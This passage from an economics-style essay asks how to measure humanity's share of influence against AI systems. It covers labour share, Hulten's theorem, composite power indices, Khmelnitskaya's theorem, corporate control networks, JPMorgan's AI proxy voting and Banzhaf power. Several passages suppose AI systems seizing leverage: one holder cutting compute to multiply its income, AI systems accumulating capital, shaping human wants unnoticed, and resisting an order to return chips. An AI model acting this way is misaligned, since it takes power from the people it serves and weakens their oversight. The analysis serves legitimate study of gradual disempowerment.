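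Physical limits are a better reason for doubt. For example, Albrecht notes that returns would diminish if machines needed land. Trammell and Patel presume that natural resources, which now earn only about 5% of the world's income, would earn 100% if solar panels and robot factories filled the planet. Landowners might then collect the income that had earlier moved from workers to robot owners.

### Labour's share is not the human share

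None of this settles how much of the world's income goes to humans. Labour's share of income can fall to zero while people own all the capital, in which case the human share is still 100%. If *w* is the share of income that goes to labour, and *h* is the fraction of the rest that goes to human owners, then

human share of income = *w* + *h* · (1 − *w*)

While labour earns 60% of income, humans keep at least 60% whoever owns the machines. When *w* reaches zero, the human share is simply *h*, and everything depends on ownership. Trammell and Patel's forecast of extreme inequality concerns how people divide *h* among themselves. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, objects that they assume without saying so that people will go on holding most of the capital. He expects that if AI systems could own property, they would end up with nearly all of it, because they would be the better investors. (Whether human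 owners would keep any power along with their income is a separate matter.)

A falling labour share is therefore a warning about what the human share will depend on, not a measure of the human share's size. It would be easy to misread in either direction, because official statistics regularly report labour's share but count all other income as going to human owners, directly or through companies and governments.

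### How a small share can hide a large dependence

Electricity and Walmart each have sales worth roughly 4% of American GDP, but the country could lose Walmart more easily. People would shop elsewhere if Walmart closed, whereas most shops would have to close if the power stations did.

Economists nevertheless have a good reason to use sales as a measure of importance. Hulten's theorem, from 1978, states that if a producer in a competitive economy becomes 1% less efficient, total output falls by 1% multiplied by the ratio of that producer's sales to GDP. The calculation requires no information about supply chains or substitutes, because prices already reflect what every user would pay for a little more.

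The theorem is exact only for tiny changes. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) extended it to larger ones in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* by working out how spending shares change. When the supply of a complement falls, its price rises by proportionally more, so its share of spending rises and each further cut does more damage. A substitute's share falls instead, so each further cut does less damage.

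In the simplest version of their model, every elasticity is the same and the inputs are in fixed supply. Output then follows the constant-elasticity formula, with each input weighted by its initial share of income. For an input that starts with 4% of income, the losses are as follows:

| Cut in supply | Output lost, elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
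| 50% | 3.8% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 26% | 9% | 5% |
| 99% | 80% | 17% | 7% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% |

The 4% share is enough to estimate the output lost from a 1% cut, because the elasticity makes no visible difference for a cut that small. With the same share, a 99% cut could reduce output by 7% or by 80%, depending on the elasticity.

During the oil crises of the 1970s, crude oil sales rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, while production fell about 13% below its trend. Multiplying the 13% by oil's original share gives a loss of 0.23% of world output. Baqaee and Farhi instead use the average of the shares before and after, which gives 0.61%, almost three times as much. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, adds that a cut of the same size would have done four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972.

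Oil has few substitutes, and nearly every industry uses it. If only some industries did, customers could switch to the products of the others. Losses are also much smaller, even when goods are strong complements, if workers can move freely into a damaged industry and restore its output. A sudden cut in supply is therefore worse than one that people have years to prepare for.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calculates that an infinite supply of software would make the United States only about 2% richer, because software is 2% of GDP and other tasks would hold output back. Jones also warns that damage to one link in a chain can be very costly, so the 2% is a fair guide to the gain from more software but a very poor guide to the loss if software disappeared.

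### If someone withdraws the compute

A value share measures what an input is worth *at the margin*, meaning how much a little more or a little less of it would matter. It doesn't measure whether anyone could manage without it. The two-input economy shows how far apart these can be once compute has grown 100-fold:

| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute's income share | 1% | 91% |
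| Output lost if all compute stops | 100% | 99% |
| Output lost if all of the scarce input stops | 100% | 17% |

If AI systems held all the compute, humans would have 99% of the income at an elasticity of 0.5 and 9% at an elasticity of 2. Humans would depend on the AI systems about equally in both cases, but the AI systems would depend on humans much more at the lower elasticity. At 0.5, nothing can be produced without the input that humans hold, so either side could stop production by withholding its input. At 2, the AI systems could lose access to the human input and keep 83% of the output. A high human value share is reassuring in this respect, but only because of the low elasticity behind it.

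The 1% figure also depends on the holders of compute competing with one another. If one AI system held all the compute and switched off 99% of its chips, total output would halve, but the system's income would rise about 25-fold, from 0.02 to 0.5. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, did something similar when its production cuts helped push the price of a barrel of oil from $3.50 in 1972 to $11 in 1974. A low value share can therefore be a sign that the holders haven't coordinated, and it could change quickly even if no chips changed hands.

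Energy raises the same problem. America's power stations account for about 4% of the economy by sales, so if AI systems took them all over, a human share based on money would barely fall. A count of gigawatts would show the loss immediately, but it would treat each gigawatt as equally important whether or not people had another source of power. It therefore can't replace an estimate of how well people could cope with the loss.

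Such an estimate is hard to get. Baqaee and Farhi could average oil's share before and after the crisis because they were writing four decades later. The share after a future loss of compute is unknown, and predicting it requires the elasticities, which economists have measured mostly from much smaller changes.

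## Combining resources that have no common price

Land, oil and chips have prices, but a seat on a central bank's board or a veto in the United Nations Security Council does not, and selling a vote is a crime in most countries. A single human share that includes political authority therefore has to be a *composite index*, which combines several indicators using a formula and weights that somebody has to choose, whereas a price-based index takes its weights from the market.

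### Averages that disagree

In a hypothetical lopsided world, humans hold 95% of the wealth and 20% of the compute, and make 50% of the consequential decisions. In a hypothetical even world, all three shares are 50%.

| Human score | Lopsided world | Even world |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 55 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 46 | 50 |
| Minimum | 20 | 50 |

The arithmetic mean adds the three shares and divides by three, and it ranks the lopsided world higher. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root, and the minimum is the lowest share. Both of these rank the even world higher.

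The formulas give different results because they differ in how far one resource can make up for another. With the arithmetic mean, an extra percentage point of wealth makes up for a lost point of compute, however little compute is left. The geometric mean depends on proportional changes. If the human share of compute falls from 20% to 19%, a loss of one twentieth, the share of wealth has to rise from 95% to 100% to compensate. Humans would then own all the wealth, so no further gain in wealth could offset another loss of compute. With the minimum, no amount of wealth makes up for missing compute.

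The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum are all special cases of the constant-elasticity production function, with elasticities of substitution of infinity, one and zero respectively. With equal weights, the ranking of the two worlds reverses at an elasticity of about 1.9. The usual estimates for capital and labour would rank the even world higher, but they describe how inputs combine to make goods, and nobody has estimated how easily money replaces decision-making.

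The ranking also depends on the weights. The lopsided world stays ahead under the arithmetic mean as long as wealth has more than two thirds of the weight of compute, but it is ahead under the geometric mean only if wealth has more than 1.4 times the weight of compute.

One way to choose a formula is by convertibility, meaning how easily one form of influence can be exchanged for another. If the humans in the lopsided world could use their wealth to buy chips whenever they liked, their low share of compute would do them little harm, and the arithmetic mean would be reasonable. If the AI systems refused to sell and new chip factories took years to build, the minimum might be more accurate. The right formula could therefore change during a conflict, when people would most need the measure.

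### Scores that do not add up to 100%

In the lopsided world, AI systems hold 5% of the wealth and 80% of the compute and settle 50% of the decisions. The geometric mean of these shares is 27. The human score is 46, so the two scores add up to 73, and the remaining 27 points are assigned to neither side.

The two sides' geometric means add up to less than 100 unless each side's share is the same for every resource. This is because a geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and the two sides' arithmetic means always add up to 100. These scores therefore can't be used directly in Taylor's theorem, where the players divide a fixed total of 1.

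An obvious repair is to divide the human score by the sum of the two scores.

| Lopsided world | Human score | AI score | Human part of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| Geometric mean | 46 | 27 | 63% |
| Minimum | 20 | 5 | 80% |

The human part is 50% in the even world under every formula, so the repair reverses two of the three rankings. The lopsided world now ranks higher even under the minimum, because humans' share of compute is small but AI systems' share of wealth is even smaller.

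Both versions are valid. The unrepaired 46 compares humans with what they would have if they held everything, which is relevant to what they could achieve on their own. The 63% is relevant to a contest because it compares humans with the AI systems.

The geometric mean has a worse problem when one share is zero. If we count wealth by legal owner, AI systems have none, so their geometric mean is zero whatever else they hold. Suppose they had 99% of the compute and made 99% of the decisions. Humans would score just under 5, but that would be 100% of the two scores combined.

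### What the numbers on a scale mean

These calculations all assume that authority can be expressed as a percentage. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) consider how to combine things measured in different ways. They distinguish three main kinds of scale by how the numbers can be changed without losing information.

- On an *ordinal* scale, only the order means anything. Any relabelling that keeps the order is allowed.
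- On an *interval* scale, differences can also be compared, as with temperature in Celsius. One can multiply the numbers by a positive constant and add another constant, which is how Celsius becomes Fahrenheit. It makes no sense to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C.
- On a *ratio* scale, zero is meaningful too, as with mass and length. One can change the unit but not the zero point.

Compute is measured on a ratio scale, because converting H100-equivalents to operations per second multiplies every figure by the same number. Wealth is also measured on a ratio scale, whether in dollars or yuan, and zero wealth means that a side owes exactly as much as it owns.

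Political authority looks ordinal at best. A right to veto a law gives more authority than a right to delay it, which gives more than a right to be consulted, but no fact determines whether a veto equals three consultations or thirty. Even the order is sometimes unclear, as with the power to appoint judges and the power to set a budget. Votes and seats can be counted, but a vote in the Security Council carries a different amount of authority from a vote on a parish council.

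If one component of a composite score is ordinal, the ranking can depend on arbitrary labels. Suppose we assign 1 to the right to be informed, 2 to the right to be consulted, 3 to the right to delay and 4 to a veto, then multiply by units of compute. Humans with a veto and 20 units score 80, while humans with only a right to delay and 30 units score 90. But we could just as well label the veto 9, since that keeps the order, and then the humans with the veto score higher, by 180 to 90. Changing the unit of compute, by contrast, would multiply both scores by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged.

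Hedden and Nebel find fault with two quick fixes. The first is to treat compute as ordinal too and record only who has more, but that discards the difference between a lead of 1% and a lead of 50%. The second is to measure authority by giving each right a number, such as how many other rights it outranks, but that number depends on how finely someone has divided the list of rights.

### Khmelnitskaya's theorem

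A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya suggests that the trouble goes deeper than these fixes. It comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. Hedden and Nebel apply it more widely by treating each dimension of a concept as if it were a voter. In their version there are at least three alternatives to rank, which here are possible worlds. The dimensions fall into at least two groups, each with its own type of scale, and scores in different groups cannot be compared. A rule has to turn the scores into a complete ranking without cycles, and it should satisfy seven conditions:

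- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for any combination of scores, including zero and negative ones.
- *Pareto indifference*: worlds with equal scores on every dimension tie.
- *Independence*, *weak Pareto* and *continuity*: van Veelen's conditions of independence, more-is-more and continuity, with worlds in place of countries.
- *Invariance*: people can change the scale of each group in any way its type allows without affecting the ranking.
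- *No dictator*: no group settles the whole ranking by itself.

The theorem is that no rule satisfies all seven conditions. Any rule that meets the first six makes one group determine the whole result, and the other groups can't even break ties. If wealth, compute and authority are three separate groups, an index of influence would measure only one of them.

To see why, suppose a rule for combining compute, which has a ratio scale, and authority, which has an ordinal scale, meets the first six conditions.

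1. There may be a resource that always wins when the two conflict. By continuity, the other resource then can't break ties either, so the winner is a dictator. If neither always wins, continuity guarantees a tie somewhere between a world with more authority and a world with more compute. Suppose that authority 4 with compute 20 ties with authority 2 with compute 30.
2. Relabel authority 4 as 9 and leave 2 alone. The order is the same, so by invariance authority 9 with compute 20 must also tie with authority 2 with compute 30.
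3. Two worlds that tie with the same world tie with each other. Authority 9 and authority 4 therefore count the same when compute is 20.
4. Other relabellings, and changes in the unit of compute, extend this to every pair of authority levels and every amount of compute. Authority never makes a difference, so compute is the dictator.

Step 2 relies on the freedom to relabel an ordinal scale. If every resource were on a ratio scale and every amount were positive, the geometric mean would pass all the remaining tests, because changing a unit multiplies every world's score by the same factor. The general theorem applies to ratio scales only because it also requires the rule to handle zero and negative scores. Net wealth can be negative, but humanity's total is unlikely to be. So for the human share, the theorem is a much greater obstacle to adding authority than to combining wealth with compute.

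### Hedden and Nebel's answer

Hedden and Nebel consider several ways out before settling on one. A rule could give up continuity by ranking worlds by authority first and using compute only to break ties, but then the slightest loss of authority would outweigh any gain in compute. It could give up the complete ranking and put one world ahead of another only if it is ahead on every resource, which amounts to not combining the resources. Someone could also insist that authority and compute are comparable, but Hedden and Nebel think such comparisons are hard to make sense of, for example comparing how much a person knows with how much pleasure she feels.

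Their own answer is to reject invariance. In their example, two observers measure the length, width and height of some boxes, and one observer's numbers are all twice the other's. Either they disagree about how big the boxes are, or they agree and one of them is using half-inches. A ranking shouldn't depend on the choice between inches and half-inches. But the bare numbers are the same in both cases, so a condition that seems to cover only changes of unit also covers real changes in size.

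They therefore replace the numbers with the quantities themselves, such as 5 kilograms instead of 5. Doubling a quantity is then always a real change, and there is no general reason why a ranking should ignore it. Without invariance, many rules satisfy the other six conditions. One of their examples uses a reference amount on each dimension. For influence, we might decide that $1 trillion counts as much as a million H100-equivalents, then add up the resources measured in those amounts. If somebody reports compute in operations per second, they convert the reference amount as well and get the same ranking. For authority, we would have to choose one list of numbers, scoring a veto as either 4 or 9, and keep to it.

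Hedden and Nebel offer this rule only as proof that unlike dimensions can be combined, and they don't recommend it for anything. The rule doesn't determine which reference amounts to choose. Chips at least have a market rate to argue about, but a veto has no such starting point.

Working in percentages doesn't avoid the choice, even though a share has no unit and the theorem may not apply to it. The theorem doesn't cover absolute scales, on which no rescaling is allowed, and Hedden and Nebel mention voter turnout as a possible example. But an average of shares has reference amounts built into it. With equal weights, 1% of the world's compute counts as much as 1% of its wealth. If the number of chips in the world grows tenfold, each chip counts for a tenth as much as before. This assumes that compute always makes up a fixed part of the total value, however much of it there is. A percentage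 of authority also requires somebody to add up all the authority in the world first.

### How scholars have measured national power

Scholars of international relations have built such indices for decades to compare the power of states. The best known is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced in 1972. A country's score is the plain average of its shares of six world totals: total population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. This means that 1% of the world's military personnel counts as much as 1% of its iron and steel production.

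Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Power of Nations*, point out that by this index China overtook the United States in 1995, which few people would accept. The index also made the Soviet Union look far stronger than it turned out to be, mainly because the country put so much into its armed forces. When Fisunoglu and colleagues instead measure power by GDP at purchasing power parity, the Soviet Union never comes close to the United States.

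The scores also change when countries enter or leave the system, and this can reverse a ranking. Suppose Ruritania makes 6 of the world's 10 units of steel and has 45 of its 100 soldiers, and Freedonia, the only other country, makes the other 4 units and has the other 55 soldiers. With steel and soldiers as the only components, Ruritania leads by 52.5% to 47.5%. Then a third country joins with 90 units of steel and no army. Ruritania's share of steel drops from 60% to 6% and Freedonia's from 40% to 4%, so their steel shares now differ by only 2 percentage points. Freedonia now leads by 29.5% to 25.5%, although neither country's steel output or army has changed.

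A geometric mean would have kept Ruritania ahead, because the world totals cancel when we compare two countries. A geometric version of the index has existed since 2004. The problem does not arise if humanity and all AI systems are the only two sides. It would arise if an analyst treated rival developers' AI systems as separate sides. Humanity could then fall behind one developer's systems because another developer had built more data centres.

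Later indices have added more components and different weights. Moyer, Markle and colleagues (2024), in *Relative National Power (POWER) Codebook*, set CINC beside three alternatives: the Hillebrand-Herman Index, their own revision of it, and their Global Power Index. Grouping the components by type gives these weights:

| Index | Military | Population | Economy | Technology | Diplomacy and aid |
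|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINC | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Hillebrand-Herman | 29% | 26% | 35% | 10% | 0% |
| Revised Hillebrand-Herman | 29% | 20% | 28% | 8% | 15% |
| Global Power Index, 1816–1944 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Global Power Index, from 2005 | 25% | 5% | 35% | 10% | 25% |

The Global Power Index uses six sets of weights for different periods. Iron and steel make up a quarter of the score until 1944, a fifth until 1959 and nothing after that. Reducing their weight is sensible because steel matters less to power than it once did. But someone building the index in 1940 could hardly have known when to drop steel, and someone building an index of human influence in 2026 has the same problem with computer chips.

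Diplomacy is the closest thing in these indices to political authority. Moyer and colleagues measure it by counting a country's embassies, its memberships of international organisations and its treaties. A ratified treaty counts twice as much as one a country has only signed, and a treaty counts for more if law journals mention it more often. The formula for the Global Power Index then squares the embassy and membership figures, raises the treaty figure to the power of 1.5, multiplies the three by 99.83, 35.49 and 7.34, adds them up, and multiplies the total by government revenue. The counts are valid ratio scales, but that doesn't establish that they measure authority. The choice of coefficients is also a judgement, even though they are given to two decimal places.

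In *Geopolitics and the Measurement of National Power*, Höhn (2011) collected 69 formulas for calculating the power of states, one from 1741 and the rest from 1936 to 2010. The simplest has 2 variables and the longest 236. The average number of variables has risen from 13 to 28 since the internet arrived, presumably because data became easier to find. Höhn classes the weights as arbitrary in 73% of the formulas. Another 17% derive their weights only from mathematical or statistical procedures, and 10% use surveys of how people perceive power.

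The other two methods are not obviously better. A statistical procedure can find which indicators rise and fall together, but they may do so without either having much effect on who gets their way. Surveys record opinions about power, which may be out of date. A survey-based index of humans and AI systems would also depend on whether respondents had noticed what was changing.

CINC's makers defend its equal weights by reporting that changing them made no meaningful difference. That can be true for a country that is strong in everything or weak in everything, but not in general, as the lopsided world shows. Governments care about the difference the weights make. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *CNP Part IV Calculation Holds Keys to Strategic Competition*, China could reach first place on its own measure, comprehensive national power, without overtaking the United States in total GDP.

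Two indices can also have closely correlated levels but disagree about changes. Fisunoglu and colleagues prefer a measure that multiplies GDP by a score for political capacity, which depends on how much of the feasible tax a government collects and how long its people live. The level of this measure has a correlation of 0.98 with plain GDP, but the correlation between their yearly changes is only 0.59. Changes in the measure are almost unrelated to changes in CINC, with a correlation of 0.11. This disagreement matters to anyone watching for a gradual loss of human influence, because they need to track changes.

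### Gross and net resources

Most of these indices add up what a country has without subtracting what it needs to keep going. The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that this is their main fault. A country has to feed its people, run its schools and hospitals, police its streets and replace what it uses up in production. It can use only what is left to influence other countries. A poor country with a huge population may have an enormous GDP but very little to spare, so gross measures exaggerate the power of countries like China and India.

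Nobody has good figures for these costs over two centuries, so Beckley uses a proxy, GDP multiplied by GDP per head. He reasons that a country with higher output per person spends a smaller share of its output on keeping people alive and in order. If two countries each have a GDP of 1,000 units, but one has 10 people and the other has 100, the smaller country scores 100,000 and the larger one 10,000.

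Beckley tests the proxy on great-power wars and disputes from the past 200 years by checking whether the side that scored higher on a measure won. He finds that his proxy predicts the winner more often than gross measures such as GDP and CINC. He also follows several long rivalries, including the one between Britain and China in the nineteenth century, in which the country with the larger economy repeatedly lost. When he reruns statistical studies from leading journals, most fit their data better with his measure in place of the original.

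This is better evidence than most composite indices have. But the success rates of two such measures are closer than the argument might suggest, because the measures usually agree on who is stronger. Suppose they agree on 80 of 100 wars and get 60 of those right. If one measure gets 14 of the remaining 20 right and the other gets 6, their overall success rates are 74% and 66%, and only those 20 wars give any reason to prefer one measure to the other.

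GDP times GDP per head equals GDP squared divided by population, so, strangely, an extra person who produces less than half the average lowers a country's score. Yet some poor countries have fought very effectively. A related measure by Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz, called surplus domestic product, subtracts $3 per person per day from GDP to cover basic needs. Fisunoglu and colleagues doubt that poor societies are as bad at mobilising people as this measure implies, and they give the example of North Vietnam, which was far poorer than South Vietnam. They also find that the measure's results for great powers hardly differ from those of plain GDP.

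Beckley's proxy would be very hard to apply to AI systems because it requires a population count. AI systems that produce 100 units would score 10,000 if we counted them as a single system but 10 if we counted them as 1,000 copies, even though they can do the same things in both cases.

Subtracting costs directly avoids that problem and suits the idea of flexible influence, since a meal already eaten can't serve any other goal. Suppose humans receive 90 of every 100 units of income, and AI systems control the other 10 and need 4 of them for electricity and replacement chips. If humans spend 70 units on food, housing, schools and health care, they have 20 left and the AI systems have 6. The human share is then 77% net, compared with 90% gross. But if only bare subsistence counts as a cost for humans, and it takes 7 units, they have 83 left and their net share is 93%.

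Which of these is right depends on whether people would give up their schools and hospitals in an emergency, and on what the influence is for. A general may see a hospital as a drain on resources, but keeping people healthy is one of the reasons humanity would want influence.

### Testing an index against outcomes

In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment, Kitchen (2026) doubts that a single total for national power makes much sense. There is no common standard for comparing different kinds of power, and most resources convert into others only to a very limited extent. States also want many different things. Kitchen thinks a total might still be possible if all power served one purpose, because analysts could then weight each resource by what it contributes to that purpose.

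The difficulty that Kitchen describes also applies to the argument about humanity's share of the future. That argument concerns influence over the long run, which may seem to be a single purpose, but flexible influence is by definition useful for many goals.

Kitchen also warns against equating power with winning. The United States failed to get what it wanted in Vietnam, but few people would say it was the less powerful country. Yet in a test like Beckley's, an index that ranked it higher would count as wrong. If power is a capacity that raises the chance of success, one defeat proves little, and an index has to be judged over many contests. States have had many, but humans and AI systems have had no long series of disputes from which to calculate a success rate, and there might be only one decisive dispute.

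Humanity might lose influence without any contest. Kitchen describes a form of power that works by shaping what other people want, so that they never think of resisting. If AI systems gained influence this way, there would be no dispute to record in a data set, and even an index that had predicted every war since 1816 could miss the loss completely.

Past contests can still rule out some indices. A measure that rated the Soviet Union equal to the United States shortly before the Soviet collapse is a poor guide, and anyone who proposes to average shares of people, energy and hardware for humans and AI systems should explain why that average would do better. Past contests give weaker support for any particular weights, because both sides consisted of people, who needed food and wages and could refuse orders. GDP per head may have been a good predictor partly for that reason.

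For questions the record can't answer, Kitchen recommends simulations such as war games, which show whether an advantage on paper changes what anyone does. A company could run similar exercises with its AI agents. It could order them to hand back the chips they control and time how long that takes, or run a department without them for a week and list the decisions nobody could make. These exercises would test whether people can turn ownership or legal authority into control of a particular resource. They wouldn't give an exchange rate between chips and votes, and the results might not hold for a system that had reason to resist.

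Kitchen's last warning is that once an index becomes official, governments can end up caring about the score itself, just as people who buy a step counter to get healthy can end up caring about the steps. During the Vietnam War, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara measured progress by counts of enemy dead, with perverse effects on how the army fought. A government that had promised to keep the human share above 90% could meet its target by buying whatever resource was cheapest per point. If the index were an arithmetic mean, the government could even let AI systems take over more of the decisions, as long as people acquired enough land and company shares to make up the difference.

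## How owning, voting and deciding come apart

People can acquire more land and company shares without gaining more say over what happens to them. Someone who saves for retirement through an investment fund gets the profits on her shares, but the fund's manager casts the votes that come with them, and the companies' executives make nearly all the decisions.

Economists call this the separation of ownership and control. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means made the idea famous in 1932, when they argued that large American companies had so many small shareholders that managers could run them without answering to anyone in particular. If someone who owns 0.001% of a company spends a month finding a plan that would add $10 million to its value, she gains only $100. She does better to leave the company to its managers and sell her shares if she dislikes the results. Shareholders can still vote the managers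 out, but only if enough of them agree and bother to vote.

Separating ownership from management doesn't reduce humanity's share of influence as long as the managers are human. But it means AI systems could start running companies without anyone selling stock.

### Control through chains of companies

The gap between ownership and control widens when companies own other companies. Suppose a woman owns 51% of company A, which owns 51% of company B, which owns 51% of company C. Her majority in A lets her control A's votes at B, and through B the majority vote at C. Yet her claim on C's profits is only 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13%. The other 87% belongs to people who can't outvote her. If an AI-run company held her shares instead, humans could still own most of C without controlling it.

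In *The network of global corporate control* (2011), Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston measured this gap across the world economy. They started with a 2007 database of about 30 million companies and investors, picked out 43,060 transnational corporations, and followed every chain of shareholdings that led to or from them. The resulting network had 600,508 companies and shareholders and just over a million ownership links.

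To turn ownership into control, they used a common rule that gives full control of a company to whoever owns more than half of it and none to anyone else. They then added up the control that each holder has through other companies:

control held by *i* = sum over all companies *j* of *C*ᵢⱼ × (*v*ⱼ + control held by *j*)

Here *C*ᵢⱼ is *i*'s degree of control over company *j*, from 0 to 1, and *v*ⱼ is the company's value, measured by its revenue. If A, B and C each have revenue of $100 million, B controls $100 million (C's revenue), A controls $200 million, and the woman at the top controls $300 million. Her share in proportion to her ownership would be only about $90 million.

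The formula overstates control when companies own each other. If two companies with revenue of $100 million each had 50% control of the other, it would calculate that each controls $100 million instead of $50 million, because it counts the same revenue repeatedly around the ownership loop. Such loops are common, so Vitali and colleagues developed a method to correct for them.

"The Network of Global Corporate Control" found that 737 holders had 80% of the control over the value of all transnational corporations. They made up 0.61% of the roughly 120,000 corporations and shareholders ranked, whereas it took 4.35% to reach 80% of revenue. The top-ranked holders had about ten times as much control as their wealth would suggest. A core of 147 corporations, which together owned most of one another's shares, had nearly 40% of total control. Three quarters of the core were financial companies.

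It is less clear whether these companies use their control. Vitali and colleagues acknowledge that, according to some theories, financial institutions don't buy shares to run companies, but they also cite evidence that some do. They found no study showing whether the core had ever acted as a bloc. They claim that the top holders were in a position to exert control, through votes or private negotiations. They also combined countries with different company laws, and defend this by citing earlier work that found only investor protection made a significant difference to ownership patterns. The concentration was similar under two other models, in which minority shareholders keep some control.

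Even after correcting for loops, the formula can count control over the same revenue more than once. In the example of A, B and C, the three companies have total revenue of $300 million, but the woman, A and B together hold $600 million of control. Half of that is held by A and B, which she controls. The 737 top holders may also include some that others on the list control, so there could be fewer than 737 independent decision-makers.

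In 2007, people ran all of these companies, so the human share was 100% whether measured by ownership or control. The study is relevant to AI because it shows how concentrated control can be. An AI system that made the decisions at a few hundred financial companies could direct much of the world's business while millions of people still owned it.

### Small stakes and deciding votes

A rule that requires a majority stake for control cannot identify who controls a company in which no shareholder is close to a majority. *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI* (Pannone, Abeltino and colleagues, 2026) instead uses measures that identify the *pivotal* shareholder. If shareholders join a coalition one at a time in random order, the pivotal shareholder is the one whose shares bring the coalition over the threshold for control. The fraction of possible orders in which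 a shareholder is pivotal is their Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power from 1954.

For example, suppose that one investor owns 20% of a company, and 80 others own 1% each. The large investor is pivotal if between 31 and 50 of the small ones join first, which covers 20 of the 81 places it can take in the order. Its power is therefore about 25%, slightly more than its stake. But many small shareholders don't bother to vote:

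| Small shareholders who vote | Large investor's share of votes cast | Large investor's power |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20% | 25% |
| 40 | 33% | 49% |
| 20 | 50% | 95% |

The large investor owns a fifth of the company in every row. A fund that used AI to vote at every meeting could also gain power just because other shareholders did not vote.

Pannone and colleagues adapt two measures that extend this idea to whole networks of shareholdings. The Network Power Index simulates many random coalitions at each company and assigns all control to the pivotal investor at the top of the chain. The Network Power Flow starts from the same simulations but spreads control along the chain, so intermediate funds and holding companies also receive some. When they applied versions of these measures to two Italian companies, the bank UniCredit and the energy company Enel, they found that the ultimate owners rarely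 exercised control alone. Control came from a small set of linked financial intermediaries, some of which had considerable power despite small stakes.

If an AI-run fund sits in the middle of an ownership chain, the Network Power Index would give it no power and credit the human investor at the top, while the Network Power Flow would give it some. The Index is more accurate if the fund follows its investors' instructions, and the Flow is more accurate if the fund uses its own judgement. Shareholding data can't show which it does.

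### How JPMorgan votes its clients' shares

J.P. Morgan Asset Management, which manages about $4.3 trillion for clients, already uses AI to help decide how to vote on the shares in their portfolios. Like many large investors, it used *proxy advisers*, firms such as ISS and Glass Lewis that study the proposals at shareholder meetings and recommend how to vote. In January 2026, it decided to stop using them for American companies, according to an internal memo reported in *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (Saini, 2026). It would instead rely on Proxy IQ, an in-house AI tool that analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings.

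Accounts of Proxy IQ's role differ. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that it gives recommendations to portfolio managers. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) describes the AI more modestly, as a way to assess filings, gather data and summarise research. Torrenzano's (2026) opinion piece, *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, says the firm will rely "solely" on the platform.

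That last description seems inconsistent with how the firm says it votes. Its stewardship specialists and investment professionals make the decisions together under written guidelines. Under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's conflicts-of-interest policy, some guidelines fix the vote in advance unless the firm overrides them after a review of recommendations from portfolio managers or specialists. Other guidelines call for case-by-case decisions. In a 2025 contest for seats on the board of the energy company Phillips 66, for example, the firm's staff met both the company and the activist investor challenging it, then backed two of the activist's four candidates.

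Few proposals can get that much attention. The firm voted on 100,672 proposals in 2025 and had 31 stewardship specialists, or about 13 proposals per specialist every working day. More than 1,100 investment professionals share the work, and the guidelines settle many routine questions, but the staff still have to rely on someone's summary of most proposals. Whoever writes the summary can affect the vote by choosing what to include.

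Proxy advisers had this kind of influence long before AI did. Brian Daly, a senior official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, complained in a speech that the advisers had gained influence over companies "without having to buy a single share of stock". Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, regards this as a failure that regulators helped cause. If he is right, ownership was already a poor guide to who influenced American companies, and replacing the advisers with an AI tool moves their influence to the bank and its software rather than returning it to the savers who own the shares. Torrenzano similarly warns that JPMorgan may become a new gatekeeper.

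Daly nevertheless supports using AI for this work. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026), he thinks investment firms can use it to help them decide, but shouldn't let models that can carry out their own recommendations replace human judgement. A ban on automatic voting would be easy to check, but it wouldn't distinguish a manager who studies each recommendation from one who approves them all.

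According to the firm's own statistics, in 2025 it voted some of its shares one way and some another on 2,198 proposals, about 2% of the total, presumably because the people responsible for different portfolios disagreed. If such splits nearly disappeared after everyone began reading the same AI analysis, that by itself would be weak evidence that the analysis was determining the votes, since the mix of proposals also changes from year to year.

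### How 2% of the votes can carry a third of the power

Even a direct count of votes can mislead people about who has power. Suppose an assembly has 100 votes and needs 51 to pass anything. Two human blocs have 49 votes each, and an AI bloc has 2. Humans have 98% of the votes, but neither human bloc can win alone, and either can win with the AI bloc's help.

The *Banzhaf index*, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this kind of power. It counts how often each voter is *critical* to a winning coalition, meaning the coalition would lose without that voter.

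| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| Both human blocs | 98 | Both human blocs |
| First human bloc and AI bloc | 51 | First human bloc and AI bloc |
| Second human bloc and AI bloc | 51 | Second human bloc and AI bloc |
| All three | 100 | None |

Each bloc is critical twice, out of six times in total, so each has a third of the power. The AI bloc has as much power with 2 votes as either human bloc has with 49.

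If the human blocs agree to always vote together, they become one bloc with 98 votes. This bloc wins with or without the AI bloc, which is never critical and so has no power. The human share of power rises from 67% to 100% even though nobody has gained a vote.

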